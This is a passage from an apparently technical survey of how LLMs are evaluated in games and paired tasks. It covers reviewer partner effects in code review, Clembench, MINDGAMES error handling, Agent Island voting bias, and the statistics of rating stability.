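Li and colleagues also counted the valid idioms each player produced, which averaged between 0.75 and 1.29 per game. A typical chain therefore broke after about two idioms in total, which is hardly deep interaction. Players had almost no chance to choose idioms that are hard to continue, which Li and colleagues list among the skills the game requires. A loss after one or two moves might also reflect a misread rule as much as a small vocabulary.

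The paper gives win rates but not the number of games, which we can estimate from the fractions. When GPT-4 opened against ChatGPT, ChatGPT won 0.67 of the games, and the two players averaged 0.89 and 1.11 valid idioms. Nine games would produce these figures (6/9, 8/9 and 10/9). Across all six ordered pairings, the fractions fit roughly 7 to 10 scored games each. Multiples of those numbers would also fit, but it would be a coincidence for every fraction to reduce to such a small denominator. If there were nine games, a 6–3 result gives a 95% interval of about 30% to 93% for the winner's true win rate, so the loser could easily be the better player.

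On the reconstructed counts, ChatGPT won 25 of its 34 games against the two opponents combined. The interval is about 56% to 87%, so its first place is fairly credible for this prompt and these rules. GPT-4 won 11 of its 17 games against Claude 2, but the interval of about 38% to 86% includes 50%, so second place is still uncertain.

### Who reviewed whom

Code review has far more data and a different problem. These are the programmers' marks, with one row for each reviewer:

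| Reviewer | GPT-4 programs | ChatGPT programs | Claude 2 programs | PaLM programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | 8.57 | 8.73 | 8.20 |
| ChatGPT | 8.96 | – | 8.83 | 8.96 |
| Claude 2 | 8.97 | 8.94 | – | 8.78 |
| PaLM | 8.99 | 9.04 | 9.01 | – |
| Average | 8.97 | 8.85 | 8.86 | 8.65 |

The four averages span only 0.32 points, but PaLM's score varies by 0.76 points depending on its reviewer, from 8.20 with GPT-4 to 8.96 with ChatGPT. Such an influence of one participant on another's score is called a *partner effect*. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) gives an example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Teams of only o4-mini models averaged 11.3 points, teams of only Grok 3 Mini models averaged 14.9, and in a preliminary test mixed teams scored in between.

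In the table, all three programmers that GPT-4 reviewed got their lowest mark with it. Li and colleagues left out self-pairings, in which one model fills both roles, so GPT-4 never reviewed its own programs. Its average as a programmer therefore omits the reviewer that lowered the other programmers' averages.

It is fairer to compare two programmers using only the reviewers they share. Li and colleagues did not do this, but their table contains the numbers. Claude 2 and PaLM reviewed both GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Counting only their reviews, GPT-4 averages 8.98 and ChatGPT 8.99, so GPT-4's lead of 8.97 to 8.85 disappears. The paper also puts GPT-4 ahead of ChatGPT as a reviewer, 8.77 to 8.74, but ChatGPT leads 8.81 to 8.75 on the programmers both reviewed (again Claude 2 and PaLM).

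In the translation task, Claude 2 is the only proofreader paired with both GPT-4 and ChatGPT. With Claude 2 proofreading, GPT-4 keeps its lead over ChatGPT when translating into English (8.26 to 8.19), but loses it when translating into French (8.07 to 8.09) and falls further behind when translating into Chinese (7.84 to 7.98).

GPT-4's harshness as a code reviewer is unlikely to be due to chance. Li and colleagues report no error bars, but if the marks for single dialogues had a standard deviation of one point, each table entry, based on 500 dialogues, would have a standard error of only about 0.045 points.

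Comparing models only on the reviewers they share doesn't produce a consistent ranking either. On shared reviewers, GPT-4 beats Claude 2 by 0.055 points, Claude 2 beats ChatGPT by 0.065, and ChatGPT beats GPT-4 by 0.01. This cycle is possible because each comparison uses a different pair of reviewers. Only PaLM's last place is still supported, since it loses to each of the others on shared reviewers.

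### Estimating the partner effects

An evaluator can use the whole table at once by estimating how much each reviewer raises or lowers a programmer's mark and subtracting that amount. Psychologists use a method called the Social Relations Model for the same problem in people's behaviour toward each other. In an example from *TRIPLER*, a guide to software for the method, how much A smiles at B depends on A's general tendency to smile, B's general tendency to be smiled at, and something particular to the two of them. The diagonal is empty because nobody in such a group is their own partner, and Kenny notes in *Mathematics of the SRM* that this complicates the estimates.

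Leaving out what is particular to a pair, the model for the code-review marks is

mark = m + aᵢ + bⱼ

where m is the mean of the twelve marks, aᵢ is the effect of programmer i and bⱼ is the effect of reviewer j. With four models and no self-pairings, the least-squares estimate of a programmer's effect is

aᵢ = (9/8) · Pᵢ + (3/8) · Rᵢ − (3/2) · m

Pᵢ is the model's own average as a programmer, and Rᵢ is the average mark that other programmers received when it reviewed them. The term with Rᵢ corrects for the missing self-pairing. A model that is a harsh reviewer has a low Rᵢ, and so loses some of the credit it gained by never meeting itself. For GPT-4, P is 8.973, R is 8.50 and m is 8.832, which gives an effect of 0.035. Adding each programmer's effect to m puts all four on the original scale:

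| Model | Average in the paper | Adjusted for reviewers | Its effect as a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.97 | 8.87 | −0.32 |
| ChatGPT | 8.85 | 8.88 | +0.10 |
| Claude 2 | 8.86 | 8.88 | +0.08 |
| PaLM | 8.65 | 8.69 | +0.14 |

The adjusted marks of the top three lie within 0.02 points of one another. That doesn't prove they were equally good, because the additive model is off by about 0.16 or 0.17 points on four of the twelve marks. Some pairs may have done better or worse than the two models' general effects predict, or the judge's marks may have been noisy. One average per pair isn't enough data to distinguish these explanations.

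### Why a good reviewer might lower the mark

GPT-4 may have given good advice despite its effect of −0.32. In one dialogue, PaLM had to add up the Perrin numbers, a sequence in which each term is the sum of the terms two and three places before it. PaLM's first program used the wrong starting values and the wrong rule. GPT-4 identified both errors, and PaLM's second program was correct. But the judge read the whole dialogue, including GPT-4's account of the errors.

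Claude 2 wrote a correct but slow program that counts the divisors of a number. ChatGPT, as the reviewer, advised it to test only the numbers up to the square root and double the count. Claude 2 did so, and ChatGPT approved the result, but the new program is wrong for every perfect square. For 9, it finds 1 and 3, doubles the count and returns 4, although 9 has only three divisors. A judge that missed the error could still have given both models high marks, since Claude 2 had followed its reviewer's advice.

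Each MBPP problem has three test cases, according to *Large Language Models for Code Summarization* (2024), but Li and colleagues did not use this outside check for their scores. Running the first and last programs on these tests would have shown whether a review helped, at least where the tests covered the error.

The translation marks suggest that the judge's reading of the dialogue is part of the explanation. ChatGPT's translations into French scored 8.09 when Claude 2 proofread them and 7.90 when GPT-4 did. But in Li and colleagues' prompts, the translator finishes before the proofreader starts and gets no second turn, so the proofreader can't have changed the translation. The translator's mark was lower with GPT-4 as proofreader in five of six such comparisons. Chance differences between fresh translations may account for some of this, but a good correction may also have made the original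 look worse to the judge. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) isolated this kind of influence by having six judge models mark identical answers with and without seeing other participants' statements. On one set of questions, the statements shifted five judges' marks, four in one direction and one in the other.

Li and colleagues also found that models good at coding were good at reviewing. But the judge gave both marks in a single reply about the same dialogue, so one favourable impression could raise both. With only four models, much of the agreement comes from PaLM ranking last in both roles. The design also could not measure skill at switching roles, because each model kept one role for the whole episode.

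### Self-pairings and fixed partners

A more recent experiment includes the self-pairings. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write and review solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer could not run the code, but it returned the final program, which hidden tests then checked.

| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
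|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

An ordinary role swap would produce only two of these six results: 89.7% with GPT-5.5 writing and 82.8% with Claude writing. GPT-5.5 would look like the better writer, although alone it solved far fewer problems. With the self-pairings included, the two writers tie at 87.1% when averaged over both reviewers. Averaged over both writers, programs that Claude reviewed pass 90.5% of the time, and programs that GPT-5.5 reviewed pass 83.6% of the time. In this table, the reviewers account for the entire 6.9-point difference between the two swapped episodes. The writers probably tie despite their unequal drafts because a reviewer that may rewrite everything can repair a bad draft or ruin a good one. Xiang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 broke 13 working Claude programs and fixed only three failing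 ones. But the difference between the two swapped episodes was not statistically significant, so the table is better evidence about the design than about the models.

For four models, adding self-pairings means running 16 combinations instead of 12. Self-pairings may behave differently from other pairings, however, because two instances of the same model can share blind spots. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) found that the errors identified in different reviews overlapped by 52.2% between sessions of the same model and by 37–46% between different models.

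Song avoided the role swap by fixing the writer. Every reviewer received the same 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all generated by one Claude model and containing 150 planted errors. GPT-5.4 and a fresh session of the Claude model did not differ significantly in F1, a score that rewards finding real errors and penalises false alarms. However, one GPT-5.4 review and one Claude review together caught 56.7% of the errors, while two Claude reviews caught 42.7%. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come more from GPT-5.4's ability than from mixing models. A fixed writer makes the reviewers directly comparable, but only on that writer's kind of work. Giving every reviewer work from the same set of several outside writers would show whether the reviewers' ranking holds more widely.

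In larger teams, an evaluator can estimate a model's contribution by removing it and measuring how far the team's result falls. *Compositional RL* (2026) compared this shortcut with the Shapley value, which averages what a model adds over all possible teams. In a pool of four models, the two measures correlated at only 0.66. The shortcut gives a model too little credit when a teammate with the same abilities can make up for its absence.

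## Tournaments scored by the rules of a game

In Li and colleagues' code review, a good reviewer could lower the programmer's mark by describing the faults clearly where the judge would read them. A program that counts battlefields or compares a guess with a hidden word avoids this problem because its scores don't depend on how well anyone writes. It also takes almost no compute to run, so tournaments of thousands of games are practical.

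Where code can check the goal, a judge model seems to add little. In *SOCIALGYM*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) looked at 15,501 pairs of players who had finished the same game with different scores. A judge model that read the transcripts agreed with the game's result for 92.5% of the pairs. But the transcripts included the results, so the judge hardly had to work them out. Without the judge's mark for reaching the goal, agreement fell to 81.0%.

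A game's rules determine who won, but not why. A player can win through skill, but also because an opponent sent a message that the parser couldn't read, because the player drew the easier role, or because the other players liked its speeches.

### Dialogue games without reference answers

In Clembench, the suite that includes Taboo, Schlangen and colleagues distinguish four things that affect a score: the game, the prompts that explain it to a model, the instance (for example, Taboo with the word "ugly" and its three forbidden words) and the experiment, which is a fixed set of instances. An evaluator can therefore replace the instances without changing the game or its prompts. Evaluators don't have to write an ideal clue for each word, because any clue is good if it obeys the rules and the partner guesses the word. A developer can add a simple game in two or three hours. The 2025 version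 of the benchmark had 14 text games with 817 instances.

In the standard benchmark, one model fills every role, so its score doesn't depend on which other models are tested. The drawback is that the score measures how well a model cooperates with a copy of itself. A clue that works for a copy may fail with a different model or a person.

Both recent versions condense the results into a *clemscore* between 0 and 100:

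clemscore = (percentage of episodes completed × mean quality of completed episodes) / 100

A model that completes 90% of its episodes with an average quality of 60 scores 54, the same as a model that completes 60% with an average quality of 90, so anyone choosing between them needs the separate figures. Quality can also overstate how well a model plays if it breaks the format on the harder instances, because the average excludes those episodes.

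For the 2025 version, Schlangen and colleagues compared people with the leading model, OpenAI's o3-mini, on four of the games. The people completed every episode, and their average quality was 86.93, compared with 82.23 for o3-mini. The study asked for only 10 to 15 episodes per game, so a gap of less than five points is weak evidence that people were better.

*Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger version, which ran the 14 games in 30 languages with nine models, for a total of about 108,000 episodes. Averaged over languages, the two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 88.8 and 78.9. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 62.6, and the weakest, Apertus-1.5-8B, scored 16.0. Both commercial models beat every open-weight model in all 24 official languages of the European Union.

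These gaps are too large to be artifacts of the set-up, but some of the differences between languages probably are. GPT-5.4 scored 92.0 in Maltese and 74.1 in Romanian, and Opus 4.8 scored 75.6 in Maltese and 70.0 in Spanish. Opus 4.8 probably doesn't know Maltese better than Spanish, and the translated game files are a more likely cause. One language model translated the prompts and the rules for parsing replies, another corrected them, and native speakers checked only six languages. Hakimov and colleagues attribute near-zero completion in a few combinations of game and language to the parser. One such failure among 14 games lowers a model's completion rate by up to seven points. The team also ran each language only once, so they can't say how much the scores would vary by chance.

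Hakimov and colleagues then compared Clembench's English ranking of five of the models with other evaluations. Clembench and LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes, put eight of the ten possible pairs of models in the same order. Clembench and BrowseComp, a test of web research, put five in the same order, which is what a random order would give on average. The researchers suggest that the games measure something the other tests miss. That may be right, but a noisy ranking of five models would produce much the same pattern, and they acknowledge that the correlations are not significant.

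### What the referee does with an invalid move

In a tournament, a misread reply affects other players too. *MINDGAMES* contains the most detailed evidence on this. The competition, part of the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, drew 944 agents from 76 teams, who played 29,571 games. After an open stage in which teams could keep improving their agents, the organisers reset the ratings and held a final stage of 4,264 games. The four games handled invalid moves differently:

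| Game | Final-stage games | After an invalid move | Games with a recorded error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1,012 | The referee plays "cooperate" instead | 0% |
| Colonel Blotto | 1,491 | One retry, then the player loses the game | 8.5% |
| Codenames | 879 | An illegal clue loses the game at once; other invalid outputs can cost the turn | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | 882 | For votes, one retry, then the player is out; the referee corrects invalid moves by the doctor and the detective | 50.3% |

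The errors in the last column depend on how lenient the referee is as well as how reliable the agents are. All 339 errors in Codenames were illegal clues, such as a clue that gave away a word on the board. In Colonel Blotto, most errors were replies in the wrong format, and a few agents placed more troops than they had. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no errors because its referee counts every unreadable decision as cooperation.

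That zero is less reassuring than it looks, and the organisers concede that it is partly an artefact. In the competition's version, players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. When an agent's reply is unreadable and its opponent defects, the opponent gets 5 points for a decision that no model made. The organisers' logs keep the original text of invalid replies, so anyone could count how often this happened.

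Other studies handle invalid moves differently. Clembench aborts the episode, and He and colleagues treat an unreadable reply as no action. A strict rule lets formatting errors decide games, while a lenient one adds moves that no player chose. Readers therefore need each agent's rate of invalid moves next to its win rate, whichever rule the evaluators adopt.

Error rates also change quickly with practice. Between the two stages of the competition, the share of games with an error fell from 85.4% to 38.6% in Codenames and from 77.9% to 50.3% in Secret Mafia.

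### How a broken rule becomes a better rating

Secret Mafia shows how a player can rise without playing well. Two mafia members who know each other face four villagers, two of whom have special roles (the doctor and the detective). The mafia win as soon as they are at least as numerous as the villagers. A game can then go like this:

1. In the first night, the mafia choose a victim. Unless the doctor happens to protect that player, three villagers remain.
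2. The next day, everyone talks and votes. One villager's vote is unreadable, and so is its second attempt. The referee removes the villager, which leaves two.
3. Two mafia members now face two villagers, so the mafia have won. They have not had to deceive anyone.
4. The referee reports +1 for each mafia member and −1 for each villager. The rating model receives only these numbers, and it raises the two winners just as it would after a long and skilful deception.

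An agent that always casts a readable vote gets teammates who fail to do so about as often as other agents do, but it never hurts its side by failing itself. Over many games, this advantage can outweigh any difference in skill at deduction or lying.

The figures for the competition's *Efficient* division, which admitted only open-weight models of up to 9 billion parameters, fit this account. The top-ranked Secret Mafia agent, from the team RLGaming, made an error in 4 of its 130 games, but some other player made one in 129 of them. In 61 games, another player made a fatal error. Only seven agents were ranked and every game needs six, so a single unreliable agent could affect nearly all the results. The entry from the team Order of the Phoenix made errors in 111 of its 132 games. Games that ended early because a player broke the rules lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with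 8 to 12 for a normal game.

Colonel Blotto looks much cleaner, with errors in only 8.5% of games, but the same problem appears further down the table. These are the five agents in the Efficient division. The last column leaves out every game with an error and follows from the published counts:

| Agent | Games | Win rate | Wins by forfeit | Wins in error-free games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In2AI | 98 | 86.7% | 1 | 84 of 97 |
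| STARS | 105 | 61.9% | 2 | 63 of 103 |
| RLGaming | 243 | 48.1% | 3 | 114 of 240 |
| Corleone | 183 | 39.9% | 71 | 2 of 112 |
| Odyssean | 79 | 1.3% | 0 | 1 of 2 |

Odyssean's agent forfeited 77 of its 79 games, and the matchmaking system happened to pair it with Corleone in 71 of those. Corleone's win rate is not far behind RLGaming's, but without the forfeits, Corleone won 2 games out of 112. Unlike the plain win rate, the competition's rating model partly corrects for this, because beating an agent that always loses earns little credit. Corleone's rating was 17.4, far below RLGaming's 29.8.

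Excluding the games with errors would not be enough by itself, because Odyssean, which could hardly produce a legal move, would then have a win rate of 50%. The organisers recommend reporting forfeits alongside the ratings, and the Blotto figures show why both are necessary.

In Codenames, the organisers' count of opponents' errors needs a correction. The five agents' figures imply 74 games, of which 43 ended with an illegal clue. The column for errors by opponents adds up to 129, or three for every illegal clue, so it must also count each error for the offender's teammate, who lost the game. In2AI is listed with 34 such errors. If they were spread evenly over the other three seats, about 23 of its 39 wins were forfeits, and it won about 16 of its 31 error-free games. Since that is only about half, its overall win rate of 56.5% may be due more to reliability than to better clues.

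The organisers rank the four leaderboards similarly. They trust the Prisoner's Dilemma and Colonel Blotto most, because few recorded errors interfere with play and the top three Blotto agents in the Efficient division never forfeited. They think the Codenames ranking reflects both strategy and obedience to the rules, while the Secret Mafia ranking mainly reflects who survives other players' errors. For other tournaments, they propose treating an error rate above about 30% as a warning sign if the median broken-off game is also less than half the normal length. These thresholds sort the four games correctly, but the organisers chose them with those games in mind. The Prisoner's Dilemma would also pass this test no matter how many unreadable replies its referee replaced.

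### Role advantages

The organisers tested whether a role itself helps by subtracting each agent's average win rate over all roles from its win rate in that role. In Codenames the differences centred on zero, so it hardly mattered whether an agent gave the clues or guessed, or which team it played for. In Secret Mafia, agents did better than their own average as mafia and mostly worse as villager, doctor or detective.

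RLGaming's tests of its entry for the other division show how large the imbalance can be. With a basic set-up, the agent won 16% of its games on the village side. Improvements to its prompts and reasoning steps raised its win rate there to 60%. It won between 88% and 96% of its games on the mafia side throughout. An evaluator who tested only the mafia role would have missed nearly all of the improvement.

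Assigning roles at random adds only a little noise to the overall win rate. An agent that plays 50 games, the minimum in the final stage, will be mafia in about 17 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 3.3. If mafia members win 30 percentage points more often, 3.3 extra games in that role raise the overall rate by two points, compared with an ordinary sampling error of about seven points over 50 games. The bigger problem is that the overall win rate combines two different skills.

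He et al. rate each model separately on each side of a game. In The Resistance, a loyal majority sends teams on missions that hidden spies try to sabotage. GPT-5-mini had the highest loyal-side rating of the ten models (1296, where the average is 1000) but ranked in the middle as a spy (1076). Qwen2.5-3B also ranked in the middle as a spy (1050) but came last on the loyal side (603). They also had all players move at random to show how far the rules alone favour one side, which makes an agent's gap between roles easier to interpret.

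### When the players are the judges

In some games the rules count votes, and the votes are judgments. Murphy (2026), in *Agent Island*, took the format from the television show *Survivor*. Each game has seven players, drawn at random from the pool and known to one another only by meaningless labels. In each of five rounds:

1. Every player chooses another for a private talk.
2. All players speak publicly for their own survival.
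3. Each player votes in secret, and whoever gets the most votes leaves the game.
4. All players, including those already out, update their notes on the game.

The last two players then make a final speech, and the five who have left vote for the winner. A player needs allies to survive, but it also needs the votes of people it helped to remove. ("People" here are models, too.)

In one game that Murphy prints, a player pointed out that two rivals were using nearly the same phrases and accused them of coordinating. Three of the five remaining players, including both rivals, voted the accuser out, mostly because they thought the accusation was a weak kind of argument. Both rivals reached the final and one won, but no one could use code to determine whether the vote was a good decision.

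Across 999 games with 49 models, GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, compared with the one in seven expected by chance. It scored well above GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex in the rating model. Murphy also found that voters favoured finalists from their own provider. In finals between models from two different providers, voters were 8.3 percentage points more likely to choose their own provider's finalist (95% interval 4.7 to 11.8), after adjusting for how popular each provider's finalists were in general.

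| Finalist's provider | Extra support from voters of the same provider (points) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15.7 |
| Google | 10.4 |
| xAI | 7.5 |
| Anthropic | 3.7 |

Only the OpenAI figure is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own, so the order of the others means little.

The preference appeared even though names were hidden. A voter may recognise a familiar style, or it may find arguments built like its own more convincing. It may also have formed an alliance with a similar player during the private talks. Murphy's analysis of the final votes can't separate these explanations, and only the first involves anything like recognition.

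The effect on the final result is modest. Suppose two finalists are equally convincing and exactly one of the five voters shares a provider with the first. If that voter has a 58.3% chance of choosing the first finalist instead of 50%, that finalist wins 53.1% of the time. With OpenAI's larger figure, it wins 55.9% of the time. This is too little to explain GPT-5.5's lead, but it could decide the order of two closely matched models. These estimates cover only the last vote, and Murphy did not test the five earlier rounds, where a preference could save a player repeatedly. Murphy acknowledges that the finding undermines the scoring, because the rating model assumes that a player's strength does not depend on who the other players are.

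### Cooperative games with private information

When two players share one goal, no opponent can forfeit and no jury has to be persuaded, but the scores can still mislead if players often succeed by luck. *MT-PINGEVAL* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) uses five cooperative games in which each player has information that the other lacks. In one, each player sees a different position from the same chess game, and they have to work out which came earlier. In two others, one player describes a picture and the other picks it out from a set. In the fourth, each player sees one of two images, and they answer a question about both. In the fifth, each player has a table of invented people, and they look for the one person who appears in both tables.

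They mainly wanted to know whether models benefit from talking back and forth. They gave each player 128 tokens (short pieces of text) to spread over 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns of dialogue. With two turns, one player sends a single long message and the other answers. With 16 turns, each message is limited to 16 tokens, but the players can ask questions and react. More turns should never hurt, since the players could cut the long message into pieces and send them one after another.

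More turns usually did not improve results, and in the picture games they made results worse. On the questions about two images, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score with reasoning mode on fell from 61.5% with two turns to 58.8% with 16. With reasoning off, its score rose from 53.2% to 59.3%. In one of the picture games, the model used fewer than four of its 16 turns on average, which suggests it answered before it had enough information. The models date from 2024 and 2025, but Eisenstein and colleagues found similar trends in newer Gemini models.

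In the search for the shared person, the models mostly named one person after another until they hit on the right one. Success therefore rose steeply with the number of turns, which made this game seem to be the exception. Eisenstein and colleagues wrote a simple program that proposes a random person each turn, and with 16 turns it beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning. Without that comparison, the rise would have looked like good evidence of cooperation. The chess game needs a similar check, since guessing is right half the time and several models did little better.

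Human pairs in an earlier experiment with one of the picture games succeeded 86–91% of the time and used about 60 words per picture between them. The comparison is rough because they spoke instead of typing, had more pictures to choose from and no limit on turns. Their results still show that short exchanges can be enough for such a task.

### What a win rate supports

A win rate is evidence of a model's strength only against the pool of opponents it played, in the game and harness used. Changing any of these can reverse a ranking.

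In Secret Mafia, RLGaming's small agent finished with a rating of 27.2 and a win rate of 73.1%. Revac_8, which won the division without a size limit, had a rating of 13.9 but won 82.7% of its games. The two agents played in different pools, so neither their ratings nor their win rates show which is better. *MINDGAMES* also has a frozen set of reference opponents for later comparisons. A balanced schedule helps within a pool. In SocialGym, as in Kaggle's Game Arena, the evaluators plan who plays whom, which makes an accident like Corleone's 71 free wins much less likely.

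The choice of game matters just as much. SocialGym had ten models play 4,588 episodes across 22 games in five families. GPT-5-mini came first overall and the tiny Qwen3-1.7B came last, but Qwen3-1.7B came first in three games. One was Sheriff of Nottingham, in which merchants try to smuggle goods past a sheriff and may offer bribes. Merchants who offered a bribe were smuggling 85% of the time. As sheriff, Qwen3-1.7B inspected 84% of the bags that came with a bribe, while GPT-5-mini inspected 20% and usually took the money. Taking a bribe brings the sheriff slightly more gold than inspecting does, but the smuggler gains even more. Because the game ranks players by their gold, frequent inspection suits the ranking rule, though Qwen3-1.7B may not have inspected for that reason.

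Rankings also differ between families of games. In the bluffing games, Gemma3-4B came third and the much larger Gemma3-27B came last. To check whether such differences were reliable, He and colleagues split the episodes in half and compared the two rankings. The halves agreed well for the bluffing games, so the reversal is probably real. The ranking from the economic games was almost unrelated to the overall one (a correlation of 0.04), but it rests on two games and was less stable. The overall ranking mostly reflects the games with hidden roles, which supplied 43% of the competitive episodes and would have produced nearly the same order by themselves. A suite with more bargaining games and fewer games of Werewolf would have ranked the same models differently.

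The harness can change the results even when the model stays the same. He and colleagues had GPT-5-mini play three games against itself and gave one side a page or two of strategy advice that the model had written earlier. In Werewolves, advice based on ten practice games raised the werewolves' win rate from 37% to 67%. In The Resistance, the model wrote the advice from the rules alone and recommended that two spies on the same mission both sabotage it. This exposed both spies, and the spies' win rate fell from 33% to 2%.

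Training on the games can matter more than the size of the model. In the division of *MINDGAMES* that allowed any model, In2AI took first place across Colonel Blotto, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Codenames. It used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on those games and finished ahead of agents that ran on GPT-5 with prompts alone. The result is good evidence for In2AI's training method, but it gives little reason to think the Qwen model would negotiate better than GPT-5 in a setting that neither was trained on.

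## Repeated runs and ratings: how stable a ranking is

Two evaluators who run the same tournament with the same models will get different results, because models generate text partly at random and many games also shuffle cards or assign roles at random. How reproducible a ranking is depends on how much the ratings change between runs, compared with the gaps between the models.

### From wins to ratings

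The Bradley-Terry model gives each participant i a strength γᵢ and assumes that i beats j with probability

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the Elo scale, which comes from chess, with R = 400 · log₁₀ γ. The same probability is then

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

Only differences between ratings matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. A draw usually counts as half a win. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed results most probable. At those strengths, each participant's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

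In the Game Arena ranking of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads Gemini 4 Argon by 63 points, which the formula converts to an expected score of about 59%. The two models would have to play about 120 games to measure such a score directly with a 95% interval of ±9 percentage points. That many games would settle the order only about half the time, because the interval would include 50% whenever the measured score fell below about 59%. An 80% chance of settling it would take about 240 games. A rating model can need fewer direct games because it also uses results against common opponents, but only to the extent that a single strength value for each language model describes the results.

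For games with more than two players, the Plackett-Luce model treats the final order as a series of draws. A player takes first place with a probability proportional to its strength, the remaining players compete for second place in the same way, and so on. If A, B and C have strengths 3, 2 and 1, the order A, B, C has probability 3/6 × 2/3, or one third. With two players, the model is identical to Bradley-Terry. An evaluator could also split the final order of a six-player game into 15 pairwise results, but these would not be independent, and treating them as if they were would make the ratings look more certain than they are.

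TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed for online games, stores an estimate of each player's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate, and updates both after every game. It treats a team's performance as the sum of its members' performances plus chance, so it can rate individuals from team results if teammates change often enough. Updating after every game suits people because their skill changes over time. A fixed version of a model doesn't improve between games, which is one reason Plomecka and colleagues periodically refit a Bradley-Terry model to all their results at once.

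### The same matches, played again

In the party game Spyfall, every player except the spy knows which of 30 listed places or foods is the secret. The spy tries to work it out from the conversation before getting caught. In *Multicultural Spyfall*, Wibowo, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) had six models play the game in four languages. In each game, one model was the spy and another played the other four players. The researchers ran 598 of the games, all about Egyptian food, three times with the same match-ups.

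The same side won all three times in only 62% of these games. If coin tosses decided the winners, that would happen 25% of the time, so the result of a single game is only weak evidence about the players. The models' ratings were much more stable, agreeing at 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, because each rating averages about 200 games and most of the luck cancels out.

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
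|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1137 | 1067 | 1121 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1133 | 1157 | 1091 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1029 | 1044 | 1025 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1054 | 1018 | 1023 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1010 | 1013 | 1025 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 638 | 701 | 715 |

The 0.97 is less reassuring beside the ratings. First place changed twice, and so did third place, counting the tie in the last run. The agreement is high largely because Llama is rated so far below the other models. Without Llama, the same statistic, recalculated from the table, falls to about 0.80. Three runs of this size reliably separate the two Gemini models from the middle group and the middle group from Llama, but they don't establish an order within the groups. Even with the 9,000 games of the main experiment, Wibowo and colleagues could not settle the order of Qwen3-30B and Gemma.

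*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) checked stability in a different way. It tested 11 models on 24 games that mix cooperation and competition, with 50 episodes for each pairing of a model with an opponent, and compared the final ranking with the ranking after 30. The two had a Kendall correlation above 0.95, where 1 means that all pairs of models are in the same order and −1 that all are reversed. With 11 models, at most one of the 55 pairs changed order.

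The result supports stopping at 30 episodes, but it isn't an independent repetition, because the first 30 episodes are part of the 50. If all the models were equally good and the scores were pure noise, the overlap alone would make the two sets of scores correlate at √(30/50), or 0.77, which corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about 0.56. The observed value is well above that, so the ranking surely reflects more than noise. Comparing two separate sets of 25 episodes would have been a harder test without requiring more episodes.

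The number of runs needed also depends on the game and the pool of models, so an evaluator can't simply copy it from another study. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, had ten open-weight models play five short games, with 300 independent runs per match-up. They then looked for the smallest batch that would put 95% of the pairs in the same order as all 300 runs. In Cournot Duopoly, where two firms choose how much to produce and their joint output sets the price, 20 runs were enough. Colonel Blotto needed 200, because nearly all the models spread their troops evenly over the battlefields and their average scores differed little, ranging from 48.5 to 50.6 out of 100. A version of Colonel Blotto with several rounds, used in *MINDGAMES*, separated the agents widely.

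More runs also stop helping at some point. Mammadli and colleagues calculated the smallest gap between models A and B that an experiment would detect 80% of the time:

δ = 2.8 · √((ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / M)

K is the number of runs against each opponent, and M is the number of opponents that A and B share. The σ terms describe how much each model's score varies from run to run against the same opponent. The term ω describes how much the gap between A and B varies from one opponent to another, and increasing K does not reduce it.

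In an invented example, σ is 40 points for both models, ω is 10 points, and the models share eight opponents. The smallest detectable gap is then 16.0 points with 20 runs, 10.9 with 150 and 10.4 with 300, and it never falls below 9.9 however many runs are added. This limit probably explains why, in the real data, the share of pairs that Mammadli and colleagues could tell apart levelled off at around 150 runs. Four times as many opponents would halve all the figures in the example. The formula needs the ω term only if the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about opponents in general, since more runs are enough for a claim about these eight alone.

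### Game Arena's schedule

By November 2026, Plomecka and colleagues had results for 39 models in ten games, from 147,015 episodes. These episodes cost $1.438 million at the providers' list prices. Poker accounted for a fifth of the episodes but almost three quarters of the cost, because a poker episode is 100 hands long and takes about 258 model calls per player.

Game Arena's scheduler, which requests fewer episodes for pairs whose order looks settled, treats each game separately and works as follows:

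1. Every ordered pair of models (A in the first seat, B in the second) starts with a target number of episodes. This is 20 in most games, 40 in Four in a Row and Bargaining, and 100 in poker.
2. About every four minutes, the scheduler fits a Bradley-Terry model to the finished episodes. For each pair that has played, it computes q = Φ(d/√V), where d is the size of the rating gap, V is the variance of that gap, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A q of 0.5 means that the order is completely open, and a q near 1 means that it is practically settled.
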